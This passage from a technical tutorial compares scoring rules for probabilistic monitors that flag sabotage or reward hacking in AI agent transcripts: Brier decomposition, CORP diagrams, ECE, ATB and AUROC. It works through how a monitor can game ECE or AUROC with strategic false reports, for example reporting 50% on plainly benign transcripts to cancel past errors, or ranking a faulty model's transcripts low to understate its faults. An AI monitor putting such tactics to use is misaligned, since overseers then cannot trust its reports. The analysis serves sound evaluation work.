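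When forecasts are binned, the three terms of the decomposition don't add up to the Brier score. With ten equal-width bins, A's terms come to 0.00777, while its Brier score is 0.00757. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, trace the difference to variation within the bins and add two terms that account for it. In their example of 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea temperature, the usual three terms exceeded the true score by up to 25% when there were few bins. Siegert's terms, which are differences between whole scores, always add up to the Brier score.

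With little data, small changes to the bins can greatly change a reliability diagram. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (2021), Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan plot 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins, and get three drastically different diagrams. Putting the same number of forecasts in each bin doesn't fix this, because many forecasts often share the same value, and when that value falls at the edge of a bin, a tiny shift in the edge moves all of them to another bin.

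When misbehaviour is rare, the upper bins hold especially few transcripts. Only 100 of the 10,000 transcripts in the example should get a report above 10%. If a monitor spread those 100 reports evenly over the nine upper bins, each bin would hold about 11. In a test set of 1,000 transcripts, each would hold about one.

### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan propose a method that requires no choices from the analyst. They call it CORP, which stands for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible" and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm it uses. The method assumes only that the chance of misbehaviour never decreases as the reported probability rises. The algorithm finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the outcomes, and this curve is the same whichever proper score is used to measure the fit.

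Eight transcripts are enough to run it by hand. An outcome of 1 means misbehaviour.

| Report | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recalibrated | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |

The algorithm moves from left to right, taking each outcome as a first estimate and pooling neighbours wherever the estimates fall.

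- The first two estimates are both 0, so they stay.
- The third is 1 and the fourth is 0. That is a fall, so the algorithm pools them and gives both 1/2.
- The fifth is 1 and the sixth is 0. They too form a pool at 1/2, level with the pool before it.
- The seventh is 0. It joins the fifth and sixth and pulls their pool down to 1/3, which is now below the 1/2 of the third and fourth.
- All five therefore merge. Two of the five are bad, so each gets 2/5, or 40%.
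- The eighth is 1, which is above 40%, so it stays.

A CORP diagram plots the recalibrated values against the original reports and connects the points with lines. Each flat stretch acts as a bin determined by the data. Across a long flat stretch, the monitor's reports vary, but the outcomes provide no evidence that higher reports correspond to more frequent misbehaviour.

The method also has its own version of the three terms, which, like Siegert's, is calculated from whole scores. On these eight transcripts the monitor's Brier score is 0.245. The recalibrated reports score 0.150, and a constant report of 3/8, the base rate, scores 0.234. Miscalibration is 0.245 − 0.150 = 0.095, discrimination is 0.234 − 0.150 = 0.084, and uncertainty is 0.234. Miscalibration is larger than discrimination, so this monitor, like B, scores worse than the constant report.

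Miscalibration and discrimination are never negative, and the three terms always add up exactly. They equal Murphy's when the monitor uses a limited set of reports and the observed frequency never falls as the report rises, which is true of A, B and C. They differ when a monitor gets the order wrong. A monitor that reported 100% for every benign transcript and 0% for every bad one would have the highest possible resolution in Murphy's decomposition, because its reports separate the two kinds perfectly. CORP gives it zero discrimination, because no recalibration that preserves the order could make it useful.

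The Niamey rain forecasts include a real counterpart of Monitor B. A leading system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant base-rate forecast. The system's discrimination was 0.044 and its miscalibration was 0.066. A purely statistical forecast had better discrimination and lower miscalibration, and scored 0.206.

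In simulations, CORP's curves were closer to the truth than binned curves in nearly every setting. Binned curves with very few bins did slightly better when the true frequency was almost the same at every reported probability, which could well be the case for a weak monitor. Because CORP fits its curve to the same outcomes used to measure miscalibration, even an honest monitor will nearly always show some miscalibration on a finite test set.

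### Separating miscalibration from chance

An honest monitor's points will scatter around the diagonal by chance, so a diagram needs to show how much scatter to expect. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced a way to do this. The method treats every reported probability of misbehaviour as correct, uses it to draw a random outcome for each transcript, and computes the diagram from these simulated outcomes. After many repetitions, the ranges containing the middle 90% of results at each reported probability form a consistency band around the diagonal. Chance is a poor explanation for the parts of the real curve that fall outside this band.

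For Monitor A, the 90% ranges are as follows.

| Report | Transcripts in a test set of 1,000 | Range | Transcripts in a test set of 10,000 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 0–0.33% | 9,000 | 0.04–0.16% |
| 5% | 90 | 1–9% | 900 | 4–6% |
| 60% | 10 | 30–80% | 100 | 52–68% |

With 1,000 transcripts, a developer could not tell whether a report of 60% should have been 40%, or whether a report of 0.1% should have been 0.3%. The developer could still detect errors as large as B's. B reports 1% for each of the 900 transcripts in the low group, which implies nine cases, but the test set would contain about one.

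Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan adapt these bands to CORP and also offer confidence bands, which surround the estimated curve instead of the diagonal and show where the true curve may lie. Both kinds assume that the transcripts are independent, or at least interchangeable. If fifty transcripts of one agent attempting the same task all contain the same quirk that the monitor misreads, they carry less information than fifty unrelated transcripts, and the bands will be too narrow.

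The scale of the axes also matters when most reports are tiny. On an ordinary diagram 10 cm wide, a report of 0.1% is a tenth of a millimetre from the corner and a report of 1% is one millimetre from it. B's reports for the low group are ten times too high, but the error would be very hard to see. If both axes are logarithmic and run from 0.01% to 100%, each factor of ten takes up 2.5 cm and the error is obvious. However, a logarithmic axis can't show zero, so recalibrated values of 0% have to go on the edge, and the range from 60% to 99% is squeezed into about half a centimetre. Both versions are therefore worth drawing. The counts underneath may also need a logarithmic scale, or the bar for 100 transcripts will be barely visible beside the bar for 9,000.

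### Why the whole score should be the target

Rewarding calibration separately gives a developer no reason to prefer A to C. Bröcker points out that the base rate is always a reliable forecast, so a constant report like C's is by far the easiest way to get a reliability term of zero.

Selecting on reliability alone does more damage when the choice is between imperfect monitors. Suppose a monitor reports 0.2%, 10% and 90% for the three groups. Its reliability is 0.0011, so a developer using that criterion would reject it and keep C. But its Brier score is 0.0087, which is better than C's 0.0113, and recalibration would turn it into A.

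Rewarding resolution alone has the opposite flaw. Resolution depends on which transcripts share a report, not on the report's value, so B scores as well as A. Only the whole score makes honesty the single best policy, because a monitor has to get both terms right.

The separate terms are still useful for deciding what to fix. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares services that forecast solar flares a day ahead. A forecast from Trinity College Dublin had a Brier score of 0.193, worse than the Korean Space Weather Agency's 0.184 (lower is better). The Dublin forecast had better discrimination, 0.052 against 0.035, but its greater miscalibration, 0.034 against 0.007, outweighed that advantage. If both had been recalibrated on the same data, the Dublin forecast would have scored about 0.16 and the Korean forecast about 0.18. A team deciding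 which of the two to develop further should probably choose Dublin's.

The whole Brier score is also a better check on whether such a repair has worked. In *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, Gruber and Buettner recalibrated image classifiers and estimated the improvement on test sets of different sizes. Depending on the size of the test set, the common calibration measures could substantially overstate or understate the improvement, while the change in the Brier score estimated it robustly at every size. This follows from the decomposition, because recalibration that keeps distinct reports distinct leaves resolution and uncertainty unchanged, so any change in the expected score is a change in reliability. When recalibration turns B into A, the expected Brier score falls by 0.0198, B's entire reliability term, and a developer can estimate that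 fall on fresh transcripts without choosing any bins.

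## Expected calibration error and the ways to game it

Even a perfectly calibrated monitor gets a Brier score above zero, so the score doesn't directly show how well calibrated a monitor is. Many machine-learning papers therefore also report the expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero when every reported probability matches the observed frequency. A developer who chooses monitors by their ECE can reward reports that hide what the monitor's evidence supports.

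### How ECE is calculated

ECE is the average distance between a reported probability and the share of misbehaviour among the transcripts that received it. In the notation of the Brier decomposition,

ECE = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ |*r*ₖ − *f*ₖ|.

Expected calibration error is the reliability term with absolute gaps instead of squared ones. For Monitor B it is 0.9 × 0.009 + 0.09 × 0.45 + 0.01 × 0.39 = 0.0525, so B's reports are off by about five percentage points on average.

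Many monitors give such finely graded reports that hardly any two transcripts share one, so developers usually calculate ECE from bins, as in a reliability diagram. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) splits the error in this estimate into two parts. Binning bias arises because gaps of opposite sign within a bin can cancel. The other part, statistical bias, arises because a finite test set produces some gaps by chance, which the formula counts as miscalibration. The formula takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so gaps can't cancel across bins, and on average the measured ECE is at least as high as the same bins would give with unlimited data.

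The inflation is worst for the best-calibrated monitors. In the simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the bias grew as the true calibration error shrank. One of the better estimators subtracts an estimate of the bias, but the paper concludes that the choice between the two leading estimators depends on how miscalibrated one expects the model to be. The developer therefore has to guess the model's miscalibration before choosing how to measure it.

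*V-ECE* (2026) instead evaluates the error on held-out data. To measure the average absolute gap, the method only has to learn from the rest of the data whether the true frequency at each report is above or below the reported value. A wrong guess lowers the estimate, but only slightly where the monitor is nearly calibrated, which is also where wrong guesses are most likely.

ECE ignores discrimination, and no estimator can fix this. The true ECE, like the reliability term, is zero for both the honest Monitor A and the constant Monitor C.

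### How a constant beats an honest monitor

On a finite test set, A and C don't even get the same ECE. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 transcripts at random and calculates the ordinary ECE, with one bin per distinct report. If a count is roughly normal with standard deviation *σ*, it differs from its expected value by an average of √(2/π) × *σ*, or about 0.80*σ*.

| Monitor and report | Transcripts | Standard deviation of the number of cases | Average miss |
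|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.1% | 9,000 | √(9,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) = 3.0 | 2.4 |
| A, 5% | 900 | √(900 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.5 | 5.2 |
| A, 60% | 100 | √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 4.9 | 3.9 |
| C, 1.14% | 10,000 | √(10,000 × 0.0114 × 0.9886) = 10.6 | 8.5 |

A's misses add up to 11.5 cases, so its expected ECE is 11.5/10,000, or about 0.0012. C's is 8.5/10,000, or about 0.0008. Lower is better, so C, the uninformative monitor, gets the better score.

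For example, suppose the three groups in a test set contain 12, 40 and 62 cases, where A's reports imply 9, 45 and 60. A is off by 3, 5 and 2, which gives an ECE of 0.0010. C's reports imply 114 cases in total, which matches the actual total, so C's ECE is zero. The errors cancel in C's single bin before the formula takes absolute values.

Even a monitor that reported a miscalibrated constant of 1.2% for everything would have an expected ECE of about 0.0010, which is better than A's.

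For A, the penalty shrinks as the test set grows, because A uses only three values. For a monitor with finely graded reports, it does not shrink unless the reports are binned. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an example in which the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Honest reports are then almost surely all different, so each observed frequency is a single outcome, 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away from the report. The ECE of honest reports is therefore at least 1/3 however large the test set. On 10,000 transcripts, a constant report of 0.5 has an expected ECE of about 0.004. Using ten equal-width bins lowers the ECE of honest reports to about 0.008, which is still twice that of the constant report.

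The same paper proves that this weakness is general. For any set of reports and outcomes, replacing every report with the average of the reports never makes ECE or binned ECE worse. The result also covers two measures that avoid bins. Smooth calibration error weights the gaps between reports and outcomes by a smoothly varying function of the report, and uses the weighting that gives the largest error. Distance to calibration measures how far the reports would have to move to become calibrated. No earlier calibration measure was exactly truthful, which would require its expected value on a finite sample to be lowest when the monitor reports the true probabilities.

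### Cancelling past errors with false reports

A forecaster that learns each outcome before making its next report can do better still. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of three-event blocks. In each block, the first event is a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always does. For a monitor, these could be an ambiguous transcript, a plainly benign one and a blatant case of sabotage.

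Take two blocks in which both ambiguous transcripts turn out to be bad.

| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Strategic report | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The honest monitor reported 50% for the two ambiguous transcripts, and both were bad, so its ECE is (2/6) × 0.5, or 0.17. The strategic monitor also reported 50% for the plainly benign transcripts. Two of the four transcripts it rated at 50% were bad, so its ECE is zero. If an ambiguous transcript had been benign, the strategic monitor would have reported 50% for the sabotage instead, so it can always finish a block perfectly calibrated.

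The Brier score isn't fooled. It is 0.083 for the honest reports and 0.167 for the strategic ones.

A recalibration layer could learn to do the same if it updates after each reviewer's verdict and developers tune it to keep the running ECE low. A monitor that scores a fixed test set can't learn this because it gets no feedback.

Haghtalab and colleagues found gaps of this kind in every calibration measure they examined except proper scores. They propose computing smooth calibration error on a random half of the events and averaging over all such choices. Because any past error may be left out of the sample, a forecaster gains little by offsetting it. Honest reporting isn't exactly optimal under this measure, but its expected error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

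### Averaged two-bin calibration error

When a monitor scores a whole batch before anyone reveals the outcomes, an exact repair exists. Hartline and colleagues call it averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB. It takes three steps:

1. Pick a threshold *c* between 0 and 1, and split the transcripts into those with reports below *c* and those with reports of *c* or more.
2. In each bin, add up report minus outcome, and square the sum.
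3. Add the two squares, average the result over all thresholds, and divide by *N*².

As a formula,

ATB = (1/*N*²) ∫ from 0 to 1 of [(Σ over *r* < *c* of (*r* − *y*))² + (Σ over *r* ≥ *c* of (*r* − *y*))²] d*c*.

For example, suppose the reports for four transcripts are 10%, 20%, 50% and 90%, and the second and fourth transcripts contain misbehaviour. Report minus outcome is then 0.1, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.1. The sums change only when the threshold passes a report, so there are five cases.

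| Threshold | Share of thresholds | Sum below | Sum at or above | Squares added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| 10–20% | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.17 |
| 20–50% | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 50–90% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| 90–100% | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.25. Dividing by 4² gives an ATB of 0.0156.

The threshold has to vary because a single bin would only compare the average report with the base rate. A monitor whose reports were too low on some transcripts and too high on others could then score zero.

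### Why honest reports minimise ATB

The proof rests on the fact that the variances of independent outcomes add up. Fix a threshold and look at one of the two bins. For each transcript, report minus outcome is (*r* − *q*) + (*q* − *y*), where *q* is the monitor's belief. The sum of the first parts is a fixed number. The sum of the second parts is zero on average, and its variance is Σ *q*(1 − *q*) if the outcomes are independent. The expected square for the bin is therefore

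(Σ(*r* − *q*))² + Σ *q*(1 − *q*).

Every transcript falls into exactly one of the two bins, so the variance terms in the two expected squares add up to Σ *q*(1 − *q*) over all *N* transcripts, whatever the threshold or the monitor's reports. Only the first term depends on the reports. It can't be negative, and honest reports make it zero at every threshold.

Ordinary binned errors are not truthful, even with squared gaps, because they divide each bin's squared sum by the number of transcripts in the bin. Chance then adds a similar amount to an honest monitor's error in every bin, so this added error is smallest for a monitor that puts all its reports in one bin. Equal-count bins also solve the problem, because every bin has the same size and the division no longer favours any way of reporting. Hartline and colleagues show that a squared ECE with equal-count bins is truthful as long as ties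 are broken at random.

If the four reports above are honest, the expected ATB is (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.09)/16, or 0.037. A constant report of 42.5%, their average, has the same expected ATB because its differences from the monitor's four beliefs add up to zero. But the monitor can tie this way only if it matches the average belief on that particular batch. C reports 1.14% on every batch, while the mix of low, middle and high transcripts varies with the draw, so C does worse than A on average. Honest reporting is the only optimum over random draws.

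For a calibrated monitor, the expected ATB is the expected Brier score divided by *N*. On 10,000 transcripts, the three monitors compare as follows.

| Monitor | Expected ECE | Expected ATB | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 0.0012 | 0.00000076 | 0.0076 |
| C (always 1.14%) | 0.0008 | 0.0000011 | 0.0113 |
| B (exaggerates) | 0.0525 | 0.0022 | 0.0274 |

ATB measures squared errors, so its numbers look tiny beside ECE. The square root of B's is about 0.047, close to its ECE.

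### Monitors that name the kind of misbehaviour

Some monitors divide their probability among several labels, such as sabotage, reward hacking and no misbehaviour. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to these monitors. Computing a truthful squared error for each label and averaging the results preserves truthfulness.

Papers on classifiers more often check only the top label, comparing its reported probability with how often it is right. An error measure that is truthful for two outcomes doesn't stay truthful here, because the monitor also chooses which label to put on top. Suppose the monitor's actual estimates are 50% for one of ten labels, 10% for another and 5% for each of the other eight. An honest report adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance term. If the monitor instead reports almost exactly 10% for every label,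 with the 10% label barely on top, it adds only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a penalty for a wrong top label, which brings the totals to 0.75 for the honest report and 0.99 for the evasive one.

They also tested whether truthfulness affects rankings in practice, using image classifiers saved at many points during training. With the usual top-label errors, changing only the number of bins could reverse the relation between calibration error and accuracy, so that more accurate classifiers looked worse calibrated. The truthful errors ranked the classifiers in nearly the same order with any number of bins. But all these classifiers had been recalibrated first, and the guarantee on rankings applies only to monitors that are already close to calibrated. The paper warns that language models are often not close to calibrated after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.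 Many monitors are prompted language models trained in these ways.

### Errors measured by the decisions they cause

A calibration gap of five percentage points can harm one team without harming another. U-calibration, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore measures how much worse a team could do by following the reports than by following the best single constant, chosen with hindsight, for whichever team would lose most. Formally, this is the largest such loss under any bounded proper score. V-calibration, a simpler version, covers only teams that act when the report is above a threshold, and it differs from U-calibration by at most a constant factor.

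A team that acts on any report above 49.9% treats needless actions and missed cases as almost equally bad, with a penalty of about half a point each. If it follows Monitor B, it acts on 1,000 transcripts, of which 895 are benign, and misses nine cases, so it loses about 451 points. If it followed a constant report of 1.14%, it would never act and would miss all 114 cases, losing about 57 points. At this threshold, the team does much worse with B's reports than with a constant that doesn't distinguish between transcripts.

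U-calibration isn't truthful in sequential forecasting. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, find two causes: the measure rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, and it jumps when a tiny change in a forecast flips someone's decision. They prove that if a measure limits the losses of every team using the forecasts and gives a small error to honest 50% forecasts of fair coins, then on some sequences a dishonest forecaster can get a much lower error than an honest one.

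The conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities include a little random noise, because they then rarely equal a team's threshold exactly. For that setting, Qiao and Zhao propose step calibration error. It measures the total gap between outcomes and reports across all events with reports up to some cut-off, using the cut-off that makes this gap largest. When computed on random subsets of the events, it is approximately truthful and still limits every team's losses.

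### The limit for sequential scoring

ATB's guarantee covers a batch, which left open whether a sequential measure could also be exactly truthful. In August 2026, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no sequential measure can be exactly truthful, complete and sound. A measure is complete if a calibrated monitor's expected error tends to zero as the data grow, and sound if a miscalibrated monitor's error doesn't.

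The idea behind the proof is easiest to see for a measure that ignores the order of events. Suppose ten transcripts each have a 50% chance of misbehaviour, and the next ten are certain to contain it. Once in 1,024 runs, the first ten all turn out benign. An honest monitor then has ten reports of 50% with no cases and ten reports of 100% with ten cases, so it looks badly miscalibrated. If it keeps reporting 50% instead, it ends with twenty reports of 50% and ten cases, and looks perfectly calibrated. On long enough sequences, a complete and sound measure must give the second record a better score. A monitor that lies in this run and is honest in all others therefore has a better expected score than one that is always honest. The full proof also covers measures that take order into account, and it needs only independent outcomes.

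The gain guaranteed by the proof shrinks exponentially as the sequence gets longer, so a measure can still be approximately truthful. Gokul and colleagues start from an existing measure such as smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for chance, set negative results to zero and add a small multiple of the Brier score. Under the resulting measure, honest reporting on long sequences comes extremely close to the lowest achievable expected error.

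The allowance can be large at realistic sample sizes. One version that uses smooth calibration error subtracts *N* to the power −1/4, which is 0.1 for 10,000 transcripts. Monitor B's smooth calibration error is about 0.05, so the calibration part of its score would be zero, and only the Brier part would distinguish it from Monitor A. For a monitor that gets feedback as it works, the plain Brier score is simpler and makes honest reporting exactly optimal at every step.

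### What ATB adds to a Brier score

ATB puts calibrated monitors in the same order as the Brier score, so it isn't needed for ranking them. But it also tends to zero for a calibrated monitor, which gives a developer an absolute standard. B's Brier score of 0.0274 could come from a calibrated monitor facing hard cases, but its ATB is too high to be plausibly explained that way. If B's reports were right, its expected ATB would be Σ *r*(1 − *r*)/*N*², or about 0.0000032, and its actual ATB is about 700 times higher. A calibrated monitor exceeds 20 times its expected ATB on at most one test set in twenty.

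Spreading the thresholds evenly makes ATB less sensitive to errors when most reports are tiny. The monitor from the binning example reported 0.6% for the low group and 0% for the middle group. If it reports 60% for the high group, its expected ATB on 10,000 transcripts is only about 1.3 times what it would be if the reports were right, because its errors on the low and middle groups cancel unless the threshold falls between 0% and 0.6%. The truthfulness proof works for any way of choosing thresholds that ignores the outcomes, so a developer can instead spread them evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 100%, which raises the ratio to about 24. However, the theorems that tie ATB to smooth calibration error assume evenly spread thresholds and don't cover this version.

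### When outcomes are not independent

ATB is truthful only if the outcomes are independent given the monitor's evidence, and transcript outcomes often aren't. Suppose two transcripts come from copies of one agent, and a hidden flaw makes either both bad or neither bad, with equal probability. The honest report is 50% for each. The differences between report and outcome then always sum to 1 or −1, and ATB is 0.25. If the monitor instead reports 25% for one and 75% for the other, some thresholds separate the pair, and ATB falls to 0.20 whichever way the outcomes go. A monitor trained to minimise ATB on such pairs would learn to report different probabilities for identical cases.

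The Brier score gives the honest pair 0.25 and the false pair 0.31. It adds up a separate penalty for each transcript, and the expected total is the sum of the expected penalties even when the outcomes are related. A developer who wants to use ATB on related transcripts can keep one from each family, but this shrinks the test set. For example, a thousand transcripts from fifty tasks would be reduced to fifty if the transcripts within each task shared their flaws.

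## AUROC and detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate

The measures so far compare reported probabilities with outcomes. Many developers instead grade monitors only on how they rank transcripts from most to least suspicious. They usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, though some researchers prefer to report the detection rate at a low, fixed false-alarm rate. Neither measure rewards a monitor for reporting honest probabilities.

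### From ranks to AUROC

An ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate after each group of transcripts is flagged. The groups are sorted by report, and the most suspicious is flagged first. Monitor A's curve has three steps, shown here with the expected number of cases in each group.

| Groups flagged | Transcripts | Bad | Benign | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
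| High | 100 | 60 | 40 | 52.6% | 0.4% |
| High and middle | 1,000 | 105 | 895 | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| All | 10,000 | 114 | 9,886 | 100% | 100% |

Straight lines join the points because flagging a random half of a tied group flags, on average, half its bad transcripts and half its benign ones. The area under A's curve is 0.937.

Comparing pairs gives the same number. The test set contains 114 × 9,886 = 1,127,004 pairs of one bad and one benign transcript. A pair earns one point if the bad transcript has the higher report, and half a point if the two are tied. Each of the 60 bad transcripts in the high group outranks 9,846 benign ones and ties with 40. Each of the 45 in the middle group outranks 8,991 and ties with 855. Each of the nine in the low group outranks none and ties with 8,991. The total is 1,056,252 points, or 0.937 of the maximum. AUROC is therefore the chance that a random bad transcript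 has a higher report than a random benign one, with ties counting half.

The calculation needs only ranks. Number the transcripts from 1 at the top, let tied transcripts share their average position, and let *M* be the average rank of the *n*₁ bad ones. With *n*₀ benign transcripts and *N* in total, Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, show that

AUROC = (*N* − (*n*₁ − 1)/2 − *M*) / *n*₀.

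Monitor A's bad transcripts have an average rank of 678, which again gives 0.937. Monitor B ranks the transcripts in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.937. Monitor C gives every transcript the same report, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Why the numbers don't matter

AUROC doesn't change if a developer passes every report through a strictly increasing function *g*. The function preserves the order of any two different reports and keeps equal reports equal, so every pair keeps its score of 1, ½ or 0. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) gives this proof.

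Honest reports can therefore never be the only ones with the best AUROC. Prati and Johari point out that halving every probability or raising it to the tenth power doesn't change the ranking. The tenth power would turn A's 60% into 0.6% and its other two reports into nearly zero, but A's AUROC would still be 0.937.

The difference between A and B can be expensive for a team that acts on the monitors' reported probabilities. Suppose a full investigation costs $3,000 and each case found is still worth $10,000, so the team investigates every transcript with a report above 30%. With Monitor A, it investigates 100 transcripts and finds 60 real cases, spending $300,000 to gain $600,000. With Monitor B, it investigates 1,000 transcripts and finds 105, spending $3 million to gain $1.05 million.

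Measured results also show that a method can do well on one of the two qualities but not the other. While a language model was still working on a maths problem, Song and colleagues estimated whether its final answer would be right. One of their methods, which turned a single running score into a probability, had a better Brier score than a moving average in all nine settings of the main comparison. But in eight of them, its AUROC was below that of the best simple baseline.

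The proof covers only strictly increasing functions, and recalibration that merges reports can change AUROC. On the eight transcripts recalibrated by hand earlier, AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.80 because pooling turns five wrongly ordered pairs, but only one correctly ordered pair, into ties. The pools were fitted to the same eight outcomes, so new transcripts might not show the same gain.

### Does AUROC reward an honest ranking?

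AUROC usually rewards a monitor for ranking transcripts in the order of its beliefs, but Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, gives a case with four transcripts where another order scores better. Only three combinations of outcomes are possible in this case. The honest order puts transcripts 1 and 2 tied at the top, then 3, then 4. The better-scoring order moves transcript 3 to the top.

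| Bad transcripts | Probability | AUROC, honest order | AUROC, transcript 3 on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 only | 7/16 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 only | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected AUROC | | 31/48 | 33/48 |

Transcript 1 has a 1/2 chance of being bad and transcript 3 only 7/16, yet ranking 3 higher gives a better expected AUROC. This is because AUROC divides by the number of pairs of one bad and one good transcript. With two bad transcripts there are four pairs, each worth 1/4, and with one there are three, each worth 1/3. Ranking 1 above 3 adds 1/2 × 1/4 = 6/48 to the expected AUROC, while ranking 3 above 1 adds 7/16 × 1/3 = 7/48.

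The problem disappears without the division, because Byrne proves that the plain count of correctly ordered pairs always rewards the honest order. In this example, the expected count is 2.44 for the honest order and 2.31 for the other. On a single test set, the count and AUROC rank monitors the same way, because every monitor has the same divisor. The rankings can differ when a developer averages over several test sets, in which case adding the counts is safer than averaging the AUROCs.

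Byrne also gives two conditions under which AUROC itself rewards the honest order. One is that the forecaster knows the number of positives, which fixes the divisor. A Kaggle contest met this condition by telling competitors that exactly half of 8,960 outcomes were positive. A monitor test set with a fixed number of bad transcripts meets it too.

The other condition is that the outcomes are independent. When exactly one of two transcripts with beliefs *p* and *q* is bad, independence means that the rest of the test set has the same distribution whichever of the two it is, and so does the divisor. Ranking the first transcript higher then adds an expected amount to the AUROC proportional to *p*(1 − *q*), and ranking the second higher adds one proportional to *q*(1 − *p*). The first amount is larger exactly when *p* is larger than *q*.

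Events may not be independent when a forecaster is unsure which of two theories is right. In another of Byrne's examples, a forecaster ranks 100 events, ten of which share some feature. Under one theory, events with the feature have a 40% chance and the others 50%. Under a second, equally likely theory, the chances are 95% and 90%. The averages are 67.5% with the feature and 70% without, so the honest order puts the ten events last. Its expected AUROC is 0.496, while the reverse order gets 0.504. Under the second theory, only about ten events fail to happen, so there are fewer pairs of an event that happens and one that doesn't, and each pair counts for more.

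Prati and Johari showed that the smallest such case has four transcripts. With two or three, the honest order is always best, because the number of pairs is fixed whenever both kinds are present, at one pair for two transcripts and two pairs for three. For every number above three, some pattern of dependence makes another order better, even if no two beliefs are equal. In their four-transcript example, the other order is only slightly better, scoring 83/132 against 82/132 for the honest order.

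Feedback during scoring removes the incentive altogether. Byrne shows that a monitor that learns each outcome before scoring the next transcript can always score the new one above every benign transcript so far and below every bad one. The separation stays perfect whether the new transcript is benign or bad, so the monitor gets an AUROC of 1 without reading any of them.

### Transcripts from one faulty model

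Byrne calls the four-case example rather contrived, and neither paper studies monitors. Still, it is reasonable to infer that transcripts from one faulty model depend on one another. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a training flaw that leads one copy to sabotage a task could lead the others to do so too.

A hypothetical batch of 1,000 transcripts shows how much this could matter. A new model version wrote 100 of them. There is a 40% chance that it has a flaw and sabotaged every task, and otherwise it sabotaged none. An older version wrote another 100, of which exactly four are bad, but the monitor can't tell which. The remaining 800 are plainly benign. The monitor's belief that any given transcript is bad is therefore 40% for the first group, 4% for the second and 0% for the third.

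| Order | AUROC if the flaw is real | AUROC if it isn't | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version, old version, rest (honest) | 0.998 | 0.851 | 0.910 |
| Old version, new version, rest | 0.895 | 0.952 | 0.929 |

A monitor gets a higher expected AUROC by ranking the new version's transcripts lower, although each is ten times as likely to be bad as the others. That order puts 100 bad transcripts in the wrong place if the flaw is real, while the honest order puts four in the wrong place if it isn't. Either mistake lowers AUROC by about 0.10, but the second is more likely.

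A developer who averaged AUROC over many such batches would select monitors that understate faults affecting a whole model. A single test set drawn from many unrelated models should largely avoid this, because the total number of bad transcripts then varies little.

### Hand's objection

The statistician David Hand raised a different objection in 2009, which is that AUROC weights errors in a way that depends on the monitor's own distribution of scores. The teams from the discussion of proper scores, which incur a penalty of *c* for a needless action and 1 − *c* for a miss, can illustrate this. Suppose a calibrated monitor has one team per transcript, and each team's threshold equals the monitor's report for that transcript. Averaging each team's penalty over the whole test set, then averaging over the teams and dividing by 2*b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate, gives exactly 1 − AUROC.

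| Threshold | Share of A's transcripts with that report | Penalty per 10,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 9.9 |
| 5% | 9% | 53.3 |
| 60% | 1% | 45.6 |

The weighted average is 14.15 per 10,000, and dividing by 2*b*(1 − *b*) gives 0.063, which is 1 − 0.937. So A's AUROC gives 90% of the weight to a team that acts on a one-in-a-thousand chance, and 1% to a team that waits for a 60% chance. These weights come from the number of transcripts that happen to get each report, and nobody chose them. The same holds for an uncalibrated monitor such as B after recalibration.

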